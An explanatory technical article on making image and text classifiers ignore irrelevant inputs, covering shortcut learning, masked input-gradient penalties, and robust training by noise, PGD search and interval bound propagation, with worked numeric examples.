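# Gradient penalties and robust training as ways to make a model ignore irrelevant inputs

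## What it means for a model to ignore an input

Gradient penalties and robust training are two families of methods for making a machine-learning model ignore a part of its input that should not affect its answer. Researchers have developed them mainly for classifiers, which are models, usually neural networks, that take an image or text and return a label. A gradient penalty makes the model less sensitive to the irrelevant part of its training examples. Robust training changes the irrelevant part of those examples, at random or in the most damaging way, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway.

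Skin-cancer diagnosis is a well-studied case. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*, retrieved 19,298 photographs of benign lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Coloured patches, used as colour calibration charts, appear in 46% of the benign photographs and in none of the malignant ones. A standard network trained on these photographs came to rely on the patches. When the researchers pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions, the share of cancers the network caught fell from 88.6% to 19.1%.

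The lesion is the core input here because it should determine the answer, while the patch is a nuisance input, which should not affect it. A nuisance input is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but not once the model is in use. *CAMEO* (2026) lists several shortcuts in dermatology: the tone of the healthy skin around the lesion, the dark corners that some devices leave, and the rulers that clinicians place beside lesions they find suspicious. The ISIC patches remain a common test case, most recently in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026).

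### Why ordinary training keeps the shortcut

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average loss over the training examples, where loss measures how wrong an answer is. The loss does not measure whether the model reached a right answer for a good reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or check the location. A simple network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved. A person would have used shape, but location works equally well on every training picture.

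In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They found that models identical except for the random seed could differ widely on tests that went beyond such data. A high score on held-out data therefore does not show which rule a model has learned.

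Sometimes a model can fit the training data better by using the shortcut. Doctors draw ink marks around suspicious lesions, and the marks may reflect knowledge that the photograph lacks. If so, the model with the lowest possible loss has to use them. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the target that the core feature lacks during training, and carries none in deployment. This definition is probably too narrow, because models can also learn shortcuts that add no information during training. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied a task in which the core feature determines the label perfectly, and training still produced a model that relied on the shortcut.

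Puli and colleagues give an example in which each input has 300 numbers. One, the core feature, equals the label. Another is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times larger in scale. The other 298 are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but scored below 40% on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Training of this kind tends toward the smallest weights that classify every example with some margin. Because the shortcut is large, even a small weight on it has a large effect on the output. The model then fits the hundred or so exceptions by memorising their noise, and its weights are still smaller overall than those of a model that relies mostly on the core feature. The effect persisted when Puli and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the weights.

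Shortcuts also tend to be simple, and a network learns simple features first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a two-layer network. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, which neither input reveals alone, while a third input nearly always matches the label. The network learns to use the third input exponentially fast. Most examples then have a low loss, so little pressure remains to learn the real rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% where the shortcut holds and to 0% where it fails. The proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to become vanishingly rare. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that when exceptions stay a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the real rule but keeps the shortcut too.

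### Masks

Someone therefore has to specify which features the model should ignore, and a mask is one way to do so. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) represents each training example as a triple $(x, y, m)$ of input, label and mask. The mask $m$ has the same shape as $x$, with 1 at every nuisance feature and 0 at every core feature. It marks the patch in a skin photograph, or the background behind a leaf that the model should classify as healthy or diseased. After training, the model receives only $x$, so it cannot use the mask to delete the nuisance pixels and must already have learned to be insensitive to them.

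Drawing masks by hand is slow, but it can be partly automated when the nuisance looks distinctive. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are useful*, made the ISIC masks by cutting each photograph into regions of similar colour and keeping the regions whose colour was far from typical Caucasian skin. Nauta and colleagues found that some of these masks left part of the patch uncovered, and widened them. Masks also cover only the nuisances that somebody has thought of. The ISIC masks, for example, mark the patches but not the rulers.

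### The input gradient

Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the model's output, such as its score for "benign", where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. The parameter gradient $\nabla_\theta$, which training uses at every step, is the derivative of the output or the loss with respect to the parameters, with the input fixed. The input gradient $\nabla_x$ is the derivative with respect to the input, with the parameters fixed. For the linear model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the parameter gradient of the output is $(x_1, x_2)$ and the input gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$. Multiplying the input gradient by the mask, feature by feature, leaves only its nuisance part, $m \odot \nabla_x f$.

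To turn a list of derivatives into a single measure of sensitivity one needs a norm, a way of measuring the size of a vector, and the right norm depends on which changes one has in mind. Suppose every feature may move by at most $\epsilon$. For small moves the change in the output is roughly the sum of each derivative times each move, and the worst choice pushes every feature by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum. The result is

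$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \nabla_x f \cdot \delta = \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A limit on the maximum change per feature pairs with the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which is called the dual norm. If the limit applies to the straight-line length of the whole change, the matching measure is the straight-line length of the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) stresses that the features' contributions to the change in output add up under a worst-case change but mostly cancel under random noise. For example, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values. If the derivative with respect to each is 0.001 in size and each value can move by 0.1, the worst combined move shifts the output by 0.75, while random moves of the same size typically shift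 it by about 0.009.

### Three levels of insensitivity

"The model ignores the patch" can mean at least three things. We split the input into a core part $c$ and a nuisance part $n$, and let $\tau$ be a small tolerance, possibly zero.

Local insensitivity is a property of the input gradient at a given example $(c_i, n_i)$:

$$\|\nabla_n f(c_i, n_i)\| \le \tau.$$

Regional robustness concerns every change to the nuisance within a radius $\kappa$ of the example:

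$$|f(c_i, n_i + \delta) - f(c_i, n_i)| \le \tau \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\| \le \kappa.$$

Global robustness drops both the example and the radius. For every core input and every pair of nuisance values in the domain,

$$|f(c, n) - f(c, n')| \le \tau.$$

With $\tau = 0$, each property implies the one before it, but not the one after it. Let $n$ run from 0 (no patch) to 1 (a patch at full strength), and suppose the score for "benign" is $f = c + 3n^2 - 2n^3$, where $c$ is the lesion's own contribution. All the training photographs have $n = 0$ or $n = 1$. The derivative with respect to $n$ is $6n - 6n^2$, which is zero at both values, so the model is locally insensitive to the patch at every training example. Yet adding a full-strength patch raises the score by 1. Within a radius of 0.1, the score changes by only 0.028, so detecting the dependence requires a much larger radius.

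A gradient penalty acts on the derivative at the training examples (the local property), and robust training works within a chosen radius of those examples (the regional property). Neither aims directly at global robustness. Even a radius wide enough to cover every possible patch would secure robustness only for the lesions in the training set. New examples can behave differently, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found when they saw a striking gap between the size of input gradients on training data and on test data.

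The terms vary between authors, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of global robustness. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues give a common one in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024): any two inputs within a small distance of each other must get the same class. No classifier with continuous inputs and more than one class can fully satisfy this, because some pairs of nearby inputs always fall on opposite sides of a boundary between classes. Athavale and colleagues therefore exempt pairs on which the model has low confidence. The definition above avoids this problem because it compares inputs with the same core, so a model that uses only the core meets it exactly. It most resembles what Athavale and colleagues call global fairness, which requires the class to stay the same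 when a sensitive attribute such as gender changes and the other attributes are nearly fixed. Proving such a property for a finished network is hard, and *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019), which certified it for models of tabular data, judged the verification of global properties to be far from practical.

### Curvature and weight decay

Curvature, the rate at which the input gradient changes as the input moves, separates the local property from the other two. If the gradient at an example is zero and the curvature along the way never exceeds $h$, then a move of length $r$ changes the output by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}hr^2$. In the patch example $h$ is 6, so a move of 0.1 can change the score by at most 0.03, and a move ten times as long can change it by at most 3. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, measure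 curvature by the largest difference between the gradient at an example and the gradient anywhere within a given radius. When that difference is zero, the model is linear throughout the region. They report that the difference is typically extreme even in small image networks trained without regularisation (an added term, such as weight decay, that restrains the model).

Weight decay is the standard way to keep curvature down. It adds a term $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which pulls every parameter toward zero at each training step. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the weights of a fully connected network limit its curvature. For a network with one hidden layer and a linear output the bound takes the form

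$$\|H\| \le \|W_1\|^2\, \|W_2\|\, s,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the two layers, and $s$ is the largest second derivative of the function that each hidden unit applies. Halving all the weights cuts the bound to an eighth. Many networks use units with a sharp kink instead of a smooth bend, so that the gradient stays constant for a stretch and then jumps; Dombrowski and colleagues extended the result to these.

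Weight decay, however, does not use the mask, so it makes the model less sensitive to the lesion as well as to the patch. Ghitu and colleagues therefore object that heavy weight decay hampers learning from the core input.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

Accuracy over a whole test set can hide a shortcut completely. The usual remedy is to sort the examples into groups by label and nuisance value and to report the accuracy of the worst group. Take an invented test of 1,000 skin photographs in which the patch nearly always signals the label:

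| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, patch | 500 | 495 | 99% |
| Malignant, no patch | 400 | 392 | 98% |
| Benign, no patch | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Malignant, patch | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 922 | 92.2% |

Suppose a second classifier ignores the patch and gets 90% of every group right. Its average accuracy would be lower than the first classifier's (90% against 92.2%), but its worst-group accuracy would be much higher (90% against 20%), so choosing by average accuracy would pick the wrong model.

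In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, so that waterbirds mostly appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinarily trained network had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on its worst group, the combination of bird type and background it classified least accurately. Raising the weight-decay coefficient from 0.0001 to 1 lowered average accuracy only to 95.7% but worst-group accuracy to 21.3%. With the stronger penalty, the network could no longer fit every training image, and its errors fell on the rare group. When the training objective targeted the worst group instead of the average, the same penalty helped, and worst-group accuracy reached 84.6%. Smoothing alone therefore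 does not remove a shortcut, though it can help when the training objective discourages the shortcut.

Heo and colleagues calculate average accuracy as the mean of the accuracies for each label, so a rare diagnosis counts as much as a common one. Worst-group accuracy can only reflect groups that are in the test set. No malignant lesion in the ISIC data has a patch beside it, so the standard evaluation uses three groups and omits malignant lesions with patches, the group in which a missed cancer is most likely. Nauta and colleagues had to create that group by pasting patches into images of malignant lesions.

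## Penalising the input gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced the masked gradient penalty, a term added to the training loss, in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They treated the input gradient as an explanation of the model's answer, because changing a feature with a large derivative would alter that answer. Their method penalises explanations that involve masked features.

### The loss, term by term

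Let $x_{id}$ be feature $d$ of training example $i$, and $m_{id}$ its mask value. The model gives class $k$ the probability $\hat y_{ik}$, and the label $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The loss is

$$\sum_i \sum_k -y_{ik}\log \hat y_{ik} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_i \sum_d \left( m_{id}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{id}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{ik} \right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2 .$$

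The first term is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which falls as the model gives the true class a higher probability. Ross and colleagues call it the "right answers" term. The middle term, "right reasons", takes the derivative of the sum of the log probabilities of all classes with respect to each feature, then squares the derivatives for the nuisance features, which the mask selects. The last term is weight decay.

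Ross and colleagues decided against penalising small gradients on the core features, because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and they should be small for examples far from the boundary between classes. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the masked features, since human masks can be imprecise. An unannotated example gets a mask of zeros and contributes only to the other terms of the loss.

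Choosing the strength $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-out data, the usual method, can give a poor value when those data contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal in size. In their tests, missing this balance by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much stronger penalty overwhelmed the classification loss and left the model guessing at random. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes another failure in a two-dimensional toy problem without a mask. When the penalty far outweighed the classification loss, the gradient fell to zero in odd places, usually near the edges of the training data.

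### What the 2017 paper tested

Ross and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers. Their first dataset contained 5 by 5 pixel images that either of two rules could classify perfectly: whether the four corners had the same colour, or whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. With the corners masked, it learned the other rule. This took about 1,000 masked examples, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them.

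The second dataset combined measurements of breast tumours with four irrelevant measurements of iris flowers that also predicted the label. Test accuracy was 92%, but fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test set. After training with a penalty on those four features, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

The third, Decoy MNIST, has become a standard test. Ross and colleagues added a grey square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square encoded the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. Ordinary training gave 99.6% accuracy on the training images but 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. The penalty restored accuracy to that level. The random shades were often far from the shade a digit had in training, so here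 a penalty applied only at the training points did protect against large changes in shade. But the task was probably too easy to reveal much. Heo and colleagues report that all the methods they compared did equally well on an early version of Decoy MNIST, so they built a harder one.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a method that works without masks given in advance. They train a model, mask the features with the largest gradients, train another model with the penalty, and repeat. An expert then inspects the models and picks the one with the most sensible explanation. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the accuracy of the network trained without squares.

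### One training step

The penalty itself is older than the mask. In the early 1990s Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun published a method called double backpropagation, which adds the squared input gradient of the loss to the loss itself:

$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda\, \|\nabla_x \ell(x, y)\|^2 .$$

LeCun says the penalty he and Drucker used was meant to make the learned function smoother, and therefore more robust to small distortions of the input. Ross shows that the 2017 loss reduces to almost the same formula if every mask value is 1 and only the log-probability of the true class counts. Drucker and LeCun's penalty thus makes the model less sensitive to every input feature, as do later defences against attacks on whole images, while the mask restricts the effect to chosen features.

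A training step with the masked penalty has five parts:

1. Run the model forward on a batch of examples, and compute the class probabilities and the classification loss.
2. Differentiate a chosen output, such as the sum of the log-probabilities, with respect to the input, keeping a record of every operation.
3. Multiply the resulting gradient by the mask, feature by feature.
4. Square what remains, add it up, multiply by $\lambda_1$, and add the result to the loss.
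5. Differentiate the total with respect to the parameters, and update them.

The last part differs from ordinary training because the loss now contains a gradient that depends on the parameters. The second differentiation therefore has to go back through the calculation in part 2 and then through the forward pass. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes this as ordinary backpropagation through a network twice as deep.

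Etmann also estimated how much the penalty slows training by counting multiplications by a layer's weights, which take up most of the time. Ordinary training of an $L$-layer network needs $2L-1$ of them. A penalty on the gradient of the loss raises the count to $4L-1$, and a penalty on the gradient of most other outputs raises it to $5L-2$, because training then needs a separate backward pass for the loss. For seven layers the counts are 13, 27 and 33, so a step with the penalty should take between 2.1 and 2.5 times as long. Heo and colleagues, who used a seven-layer network on skin photographs, measured a factor of 2.3. Penalising the gradient of every class probability separately would multiply the extra computation by the number of classes. Ross and colleagues avoid this by adding the log-probabilities together first.

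Most of these networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions with flat sides. Within each region, its logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, are linear in the input, so their input gradient is constant. Training can still lower a penalty on this gradient because the gradient depends on the weights. The biases, the constants that units add to their inputs, affect the gradient only when changing them moves an example into another region. In Etmann's formulas, the gradient of the penalty with respect to each bias is therefore zero.

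This limits how much a penalty on the logits' input gradient can help with larger changes in the nuisance. If the penalty brings the gradient with respect to the nuisance to zero at a training example, changing the nuisance within that example's region doesn't change the logits. But the penalty has zero gradient with respect to the biases, which help determine where the region ends, and it directly affects the slope in the next region only if another training example lies there.

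### Which quantity to differentiate

Gradient penalties differ in the output they differentiate, and the choice can decide whether the penalty works at all. Take a logistic classifier, which has a single logit $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and gives class 1 the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Let the weights be $(1, 2)$, let the second feature be the nuisance, and let the true class be 1. At the input $(1, 1)$ the logit is 3 and $p$ is about 0.953. At $(2, 2)$ the logit is 6 and $p$ is about 0.998. The derivatives with respect to the nuisance are:

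| Quantity differentiated | Gradient at (1, 1) | Its square | Gradient at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Loss | −0.095 | 0.009 | −0.005 |
| Sum of both log-probabilities | −1.81 | 3.28 | −1.99 |

The gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)w_2$, the model's error on the example times the nuisance weight. Once the model is confident and right, the error and the squared gradient are both close to zero, although the model depends on the nuisance as much as before. Increasing the nuisance weight can even reduce the penalty. If $w_2$ rises from 2 to 2.1, the size of the loss gradient at $(1,1)$ falls from 0.0949 to 0.0905, because the error falls by a larger factor than the weight rises. A penalty on the squared gradient of the logit would rise from 4 to 4.41.

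The sum of the log-probabilities does not have this problem. Its gradient is $(1-2p)w_2$, which approaches the full weight in size as the model becomes confident. With $K$ classes and a logit $z_k$ for each, the two gradients are

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_k (\hat y_k - y_k)\, \nabla_x z_k, \qquad \nabla_x \sum_k \log \hat y_k = \sum_k (1 - K\hat y_k)\, \nabla_x z_k .$$

The factors in the first formula are all zero when the prediction matches the label, while those in the second are all zero only when every class is equally likely. The summed version of the penalty is therefore zero at inputs where the model is completely undecided, but the classification loss pushes training examples away from such points.

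Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks against attacks, makes them extremely confident in their predictions. Ross found that on two sets of images of digits and letters, the loss gradients of distilled networks became so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and an attack that follows the loss gradient usually left the images unchanged. But the same networks had enormous gradients when Ross differentiated the log-probabilities of classes they had not predicted. They were no more robust than undefended networks, and were often less robust.

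The difference may matter less in practice for the masked penalty. Ross and colleagues also tried penalising the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability alone, which vanishes for confident answers just as the loss gradient does. They found the sum slightly more stable, but the results were comparable. One possible reason is that the penalty acts from the start of training, before the model is confident.

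For a linear model, the derivative of the logit with respect to the nuisance is $w_2$ at every input, so the penalty on each masked example is $w_2^2$, which is weight decay on the nuisance weight alone. Reducing this penalty to zero makes the model ignore the nuisance at every input, so the model is globally robust to it. For a nonlinear network, a zero penalty on the masked examples does not guarantee global robustness unless the network's curvature is low.

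### A shortcut through finite differences

Differentiating twice is slow in large networks. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, replace the gradient's length with the change in the loss over a short step:

$$\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|^2 \approx \left( \frac{\ell(x + hd) - \ell(x)}{h} \right)^2, \qquad d = \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x)}{\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|} .$$

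An ordinary backward pass gives the direction $d$, which the method then treats as a fixed vector. The model runs forward again on the shifted input $x + hd$, and a second ordinary backward pass differentiates the squared difference with respect to the parameters, so the method never has to differentiate through an earlier derivative.

Finlay and Oberman used a step of $h = 0.01$. They found the method about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks of the size used for MNIST, and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, training took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without a penalty.

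They penalised the gradient with respect to the whole image, but the formula also works with a mask if $d$ is the masked gradient divided by its length. In the logistic example, the masked gradient points along the second feature, so the step goes from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 0.99)$. The loss rises from 0.04859 to 0.04954, which gives an estimate of 0.0958 for the masked gradient's length. The true value is 0.0949.

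The small discrepancy comes from curvature, and Finlay and Oberman regard it as useful. Because the penalty measures the change in the loss over the distance $h$, lowering it also discourages upward curvature within that distance. The benefit is modest for a nuisance that changes a lot, such as a coloured patch appearing, because that change is far larger than a step of 0.01. The method also misses a slope that begins away from the example. Where the gradient is exactly zero, there is no direction to step in, and Finlay and Oberman set $d$ to zero. In the earlier patch example, with the score $c + 3n^2 - 2n^3$, the penalty would therefore be zero at both training values of $n$, whatever the size of $h$.

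### Replacing the raw gradient

A penalty can use other measures of how much a feature matters, if the measure can be differentiated with respect to the parameters. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over many noisy copies of an example, so it covers a neighbourhood instead of a point. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the example, and multiplies the average by the difference between the example and the baseline. Contextual decomposition, which Rieger and colleagues used, splits the calculation inside the network into a part due to the masked features and a part due to the rest, and their penalty reduces the contribution of the masked part. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a training example were different or missing. Ross expects them to take too much computation to use in the loss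 of a large network.

Averaging can expose a dependence that the raw gradient misses. In the patch example the raw gradient is zero at $n = 1$, but integrated gradients with a baseline of $n = 0$ gives 1, the full effect of the patch. For a photograph without a patch, integrated gradients gives 0 because the example and the baseline have the same $n$. Averaging can also hide a dependence. Near $n = 1$ the score rises on one side and falls on the other, so with noise of standard deviation 0.1 the slopes nearly cancel and SmoothGrad gives only −0.06. Ross raises a similar concern that, for real images, methods that smooth away the gradients of background pixels may conceal the model's sensitivity to them.

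The more elaborate measures have not clearly done better than the raw gradient. On their harder version of Decoy MNIST, Heo and colleagues got an average accuracy of 72.5% when penalising the raw gradient, 26.7% with integrated gradients and 14.5% with contextual decomposition. Rieger and colleagues had found contextual decomposition better on skin photographs, but they started from a network already trained on other images and used a different accuracy metric.

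### Shrinking every gradient at once

The penalty depends only on the size of the nuisance gradient, not on its size relative to the core gradient, so training can lower the penalty by making the model less sensitive to all inputs. Heo and colleagues identify this as a side effect of leaving importance scores unnormalised, as is usually done.

Adding a second layer to the logistic classifier shows the mechanism. Let the logit be $z = v(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, with $v = 1$ and the same weights $(1, 2)$ as before. The logit penalty is now $v^2w_2^2$. Its derivative is 4 with respect to the nuisance weight $w_2$ but 8 with respect to the shared weight $v$, so gradient descent on the penalty reduces $v$ faster, even though $v$ also scales the core feature. Halving $v$ cuts the penalty from 4 to 1, while the nuisance gradient remains twice the core gradient. It also raises the classification loss at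 the input $(1, 1)$ from 0.05 to 0.20, but a strong enough penalty outweighs this increase. Shrinking $v$ would not reduce a penalty on the ratio of the two gradients.

Heo and colleagues found signs of the effect in trained networks. On their version of Decoy MNIST, in which half of each image is a nuisance, they compared a gradient penalty with certified training, which penalises a proven bound on the harm that changes to the nuisance can do. The median size of the nuisance gradient was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with certified training. Relative to the core gradient, it was 0.26 with the gradient penalty and 0.05 with certified training. The network trained with the gradient penalty therefore depended more on the nuisance relative to the core, so its core gradient must have been tiny too.

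Their pictures of plant leaves suggest the same problem. The gradient penalty moved the most important pixels from the background onto the leaf, but only onto a small part of it, whereas the model with certified training used a wider area. Heo and colleagues think over-smoothing is the likely cause. If so, a strong gradient penalty makes it harder for the model to learn from the core input, as heavy weight decay does.

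## Training on changed inputs: noise, attacks and certified bounds

A gradient penalty is computed at the training examples and can miss a dependence on the nuisance that begins some distance away from them. Robust training covers that distance by training the model on inputs whose nuisance has been changed. Most of its methods come from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a network through changes too small for a person to notice. Heo and colleagues adapted these methods by using masks to restrict the changes to the nuisance, where they are usually much larger than in adversarial examples.

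### The masked objective

Heo and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \alpha \max_{|\delta_j| \le \kappa} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta \odot m_i), y_i\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and the second is the highest loss that any allowed change $\delta$ can cause. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much this worst case counts. Each feature may move by at most the radius $\kappa$, and multiplying by the mask keeps the core features fixed. An ISIC photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, but if its patch covers 50 by 50 pixels, the change can alter only 7,500 of them.

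If the worst-case loss is low, the model is robust across the whole region of allowed changes. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class, so if the worst loss is 0.05, that probability is at least $e^{-0.05}$, or about 0.95, for every allowed change.

The maximum is hard to find. For ReLU networks, exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network, as De Palma explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Heo and colleagues therefore tried three approximations: an average over random noise (Avg-Ex), a search by projected gradient descent (PGD-Ex), and a bound from interval bound propagation (IBP-Ex).

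A small invented network shows how they differ. It receives a core input $c = 2$ and a nuisance $n = 1$, and the radius is 1, so $n$ can lie anywhere from 0 to 2. The true class has logit $\text{ReLU}(c + n)$ and the only other class has logit $\text{ReLU}(2n - c)$. At $n = 1$ the true class leads by 3, which gives a loss of 0.049. The lead shrinks to 2 at both ends of the range, so the network is right throughout and its true worst-case loss is 0.127.

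### Averaging over random noise

Avg-Ex draws several noise vectors from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each by the mask, adds each to the example, and averages the resulting losses. Heo and colleagues tried values of $\sigma$ from 0.03 to 2. The method is easy to program and needs no search.

Its weakness is that an average can be far below the maximum. In the small network, noise spread evenly over the allowed range gives an average loss of 0.082. For small noise, the average is approximately

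$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(x + \delta \odot m) \approx \ell(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_j m_j \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial x_j^2}.$$

Only the curvature of the loss appears, because the noise moves a feature up as often as down and the effects of the slope cancel. For the logistic classifier from the previous section, with weights $(1, 2)$ at the input $(1, 1)$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the nuisance raises the average loss by about 0.0009, whereas the worst change of size 0.1 raises it by 0.0104. Random noise therefore puts much less pressure on the model to ignore the nuisance, and this pressure weakens further as the number of nuisance features grows.

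### Searching for a harmful change

PGD-Ex looks for the worst change by following the gradient of the loss uphill:

1. Start at the example, or at a random point within the radius.
2. Differentiate the loss with respect to the input, and multiply the gradient by the mask.
3. Move every masked feature by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a feature has moved more than $\kappa$ from its original value, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection that gives the method its name.
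5. Repeat from the second step, then compute the loss at the last point and use it in place of the maximum.

The training step then holds the change fixed and updates the parameters as usual, so PGD-Ex never has to differentiate a gradient. In the small network, a search starting at $n = 1$ moves down to $n = 0$ and finds the true worst loss of 0.127.

The search can also fail. In the earlier patch example, with the score $c + 3n^2 - 2n^3$, a search that starts exactly at a photograph without a patch never moves, because the gradient there is zero. A random start solves this problem. From $n = 0.05$, the search reaches the full patch in four steps of 0.25 if the radius is 1.

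More generally, the loss can have several peaks within the radius, and PGD may stop at a low one. Heo and colleagues suggest that this is why their PGD-trained model lost more accuracy than their IBP-trained model when they painted over the patches in skin photographs. Ghitu and colleagues add that large networks tend to learn the patterns in the attacks, which may leave them vulnerable to other changes.

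### Carrying an interval through the network

IBP-Ex starts with an interval for every input feature, from $x - \kappa m$ to $x + \kappa m$, which has zero width for core features. For each value in the network, it then calculates an interval that is certain to contain every result the allowed changes can produce, without trying out particular changes.

At a linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, the calculation is simplest with the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of each interval:

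$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are there because the worst combination pushes each input in whichever direction moves the output furthest. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it turns the interval $[l, u]$ into $[\max(0, l), \max(0, u)]$.

In the small network, the inputs $(c, n)$ have centres $(2, 1)$ and half-widths $(0, 1)$. The sum $c + n$ has centre 3 and half-width 1, so it lies in $[2, 4]$. The difference $2n - c$ has centre 0 and half-width 2, so it lies in $[-2, 2]$. After the ReLUs, the intervals are $[2, 4]$ for the true class and $[0, 2]$ for the other.

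The method then forms the worst-case logits by taking the lower limit for the true class and the upper limit for every other class:

$$\tilde z_k = \begin{cases} l_k & \text{if } k \text{ is the true class,} \\ u_k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here both worst-case logits are 2, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.693. This is a valid upper bound on the loss within the radius, but the actual loss is always much lower, because the bound combines the true class's lowest logit, which occurs at $n = 0$, with the other class's highest, which occurs at $n = 2$.

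| Way of estimating the worst loss | Result in the small network |
|---|---|
| No change to the nuisance | 0.049 |
| Average over even noise | 0.082 |
| PGD | 0.127 |
| Exact maximum | 0.127 |
| IBP | 0.693 |

Averaging and PGD can under-estimate the harm but never over-estimate it. A low PGD loss therefore doesn't prove that the model is robust, since a better search might still find a harmful change. IBP can only over-estimate the harm, so if the IBP loss on a training example is low, the model is provably robust around that example. But IBP also trains the model against combinations of activations that no allowed input can produce, which can lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

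### Why the bounds become loose in deep networks

Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide. For example, $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(z)$ is always 0, but when $z$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, interval arithmetic gives it the interval $[-1, 1]$. This happens because it gives each ReLU the interval $[0, 1]$ and then subtracts them as if they could vary independently. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that interval arithmetic ignores the dependencies between the inputs to a layer, and that the resulting errors grow through further layers.

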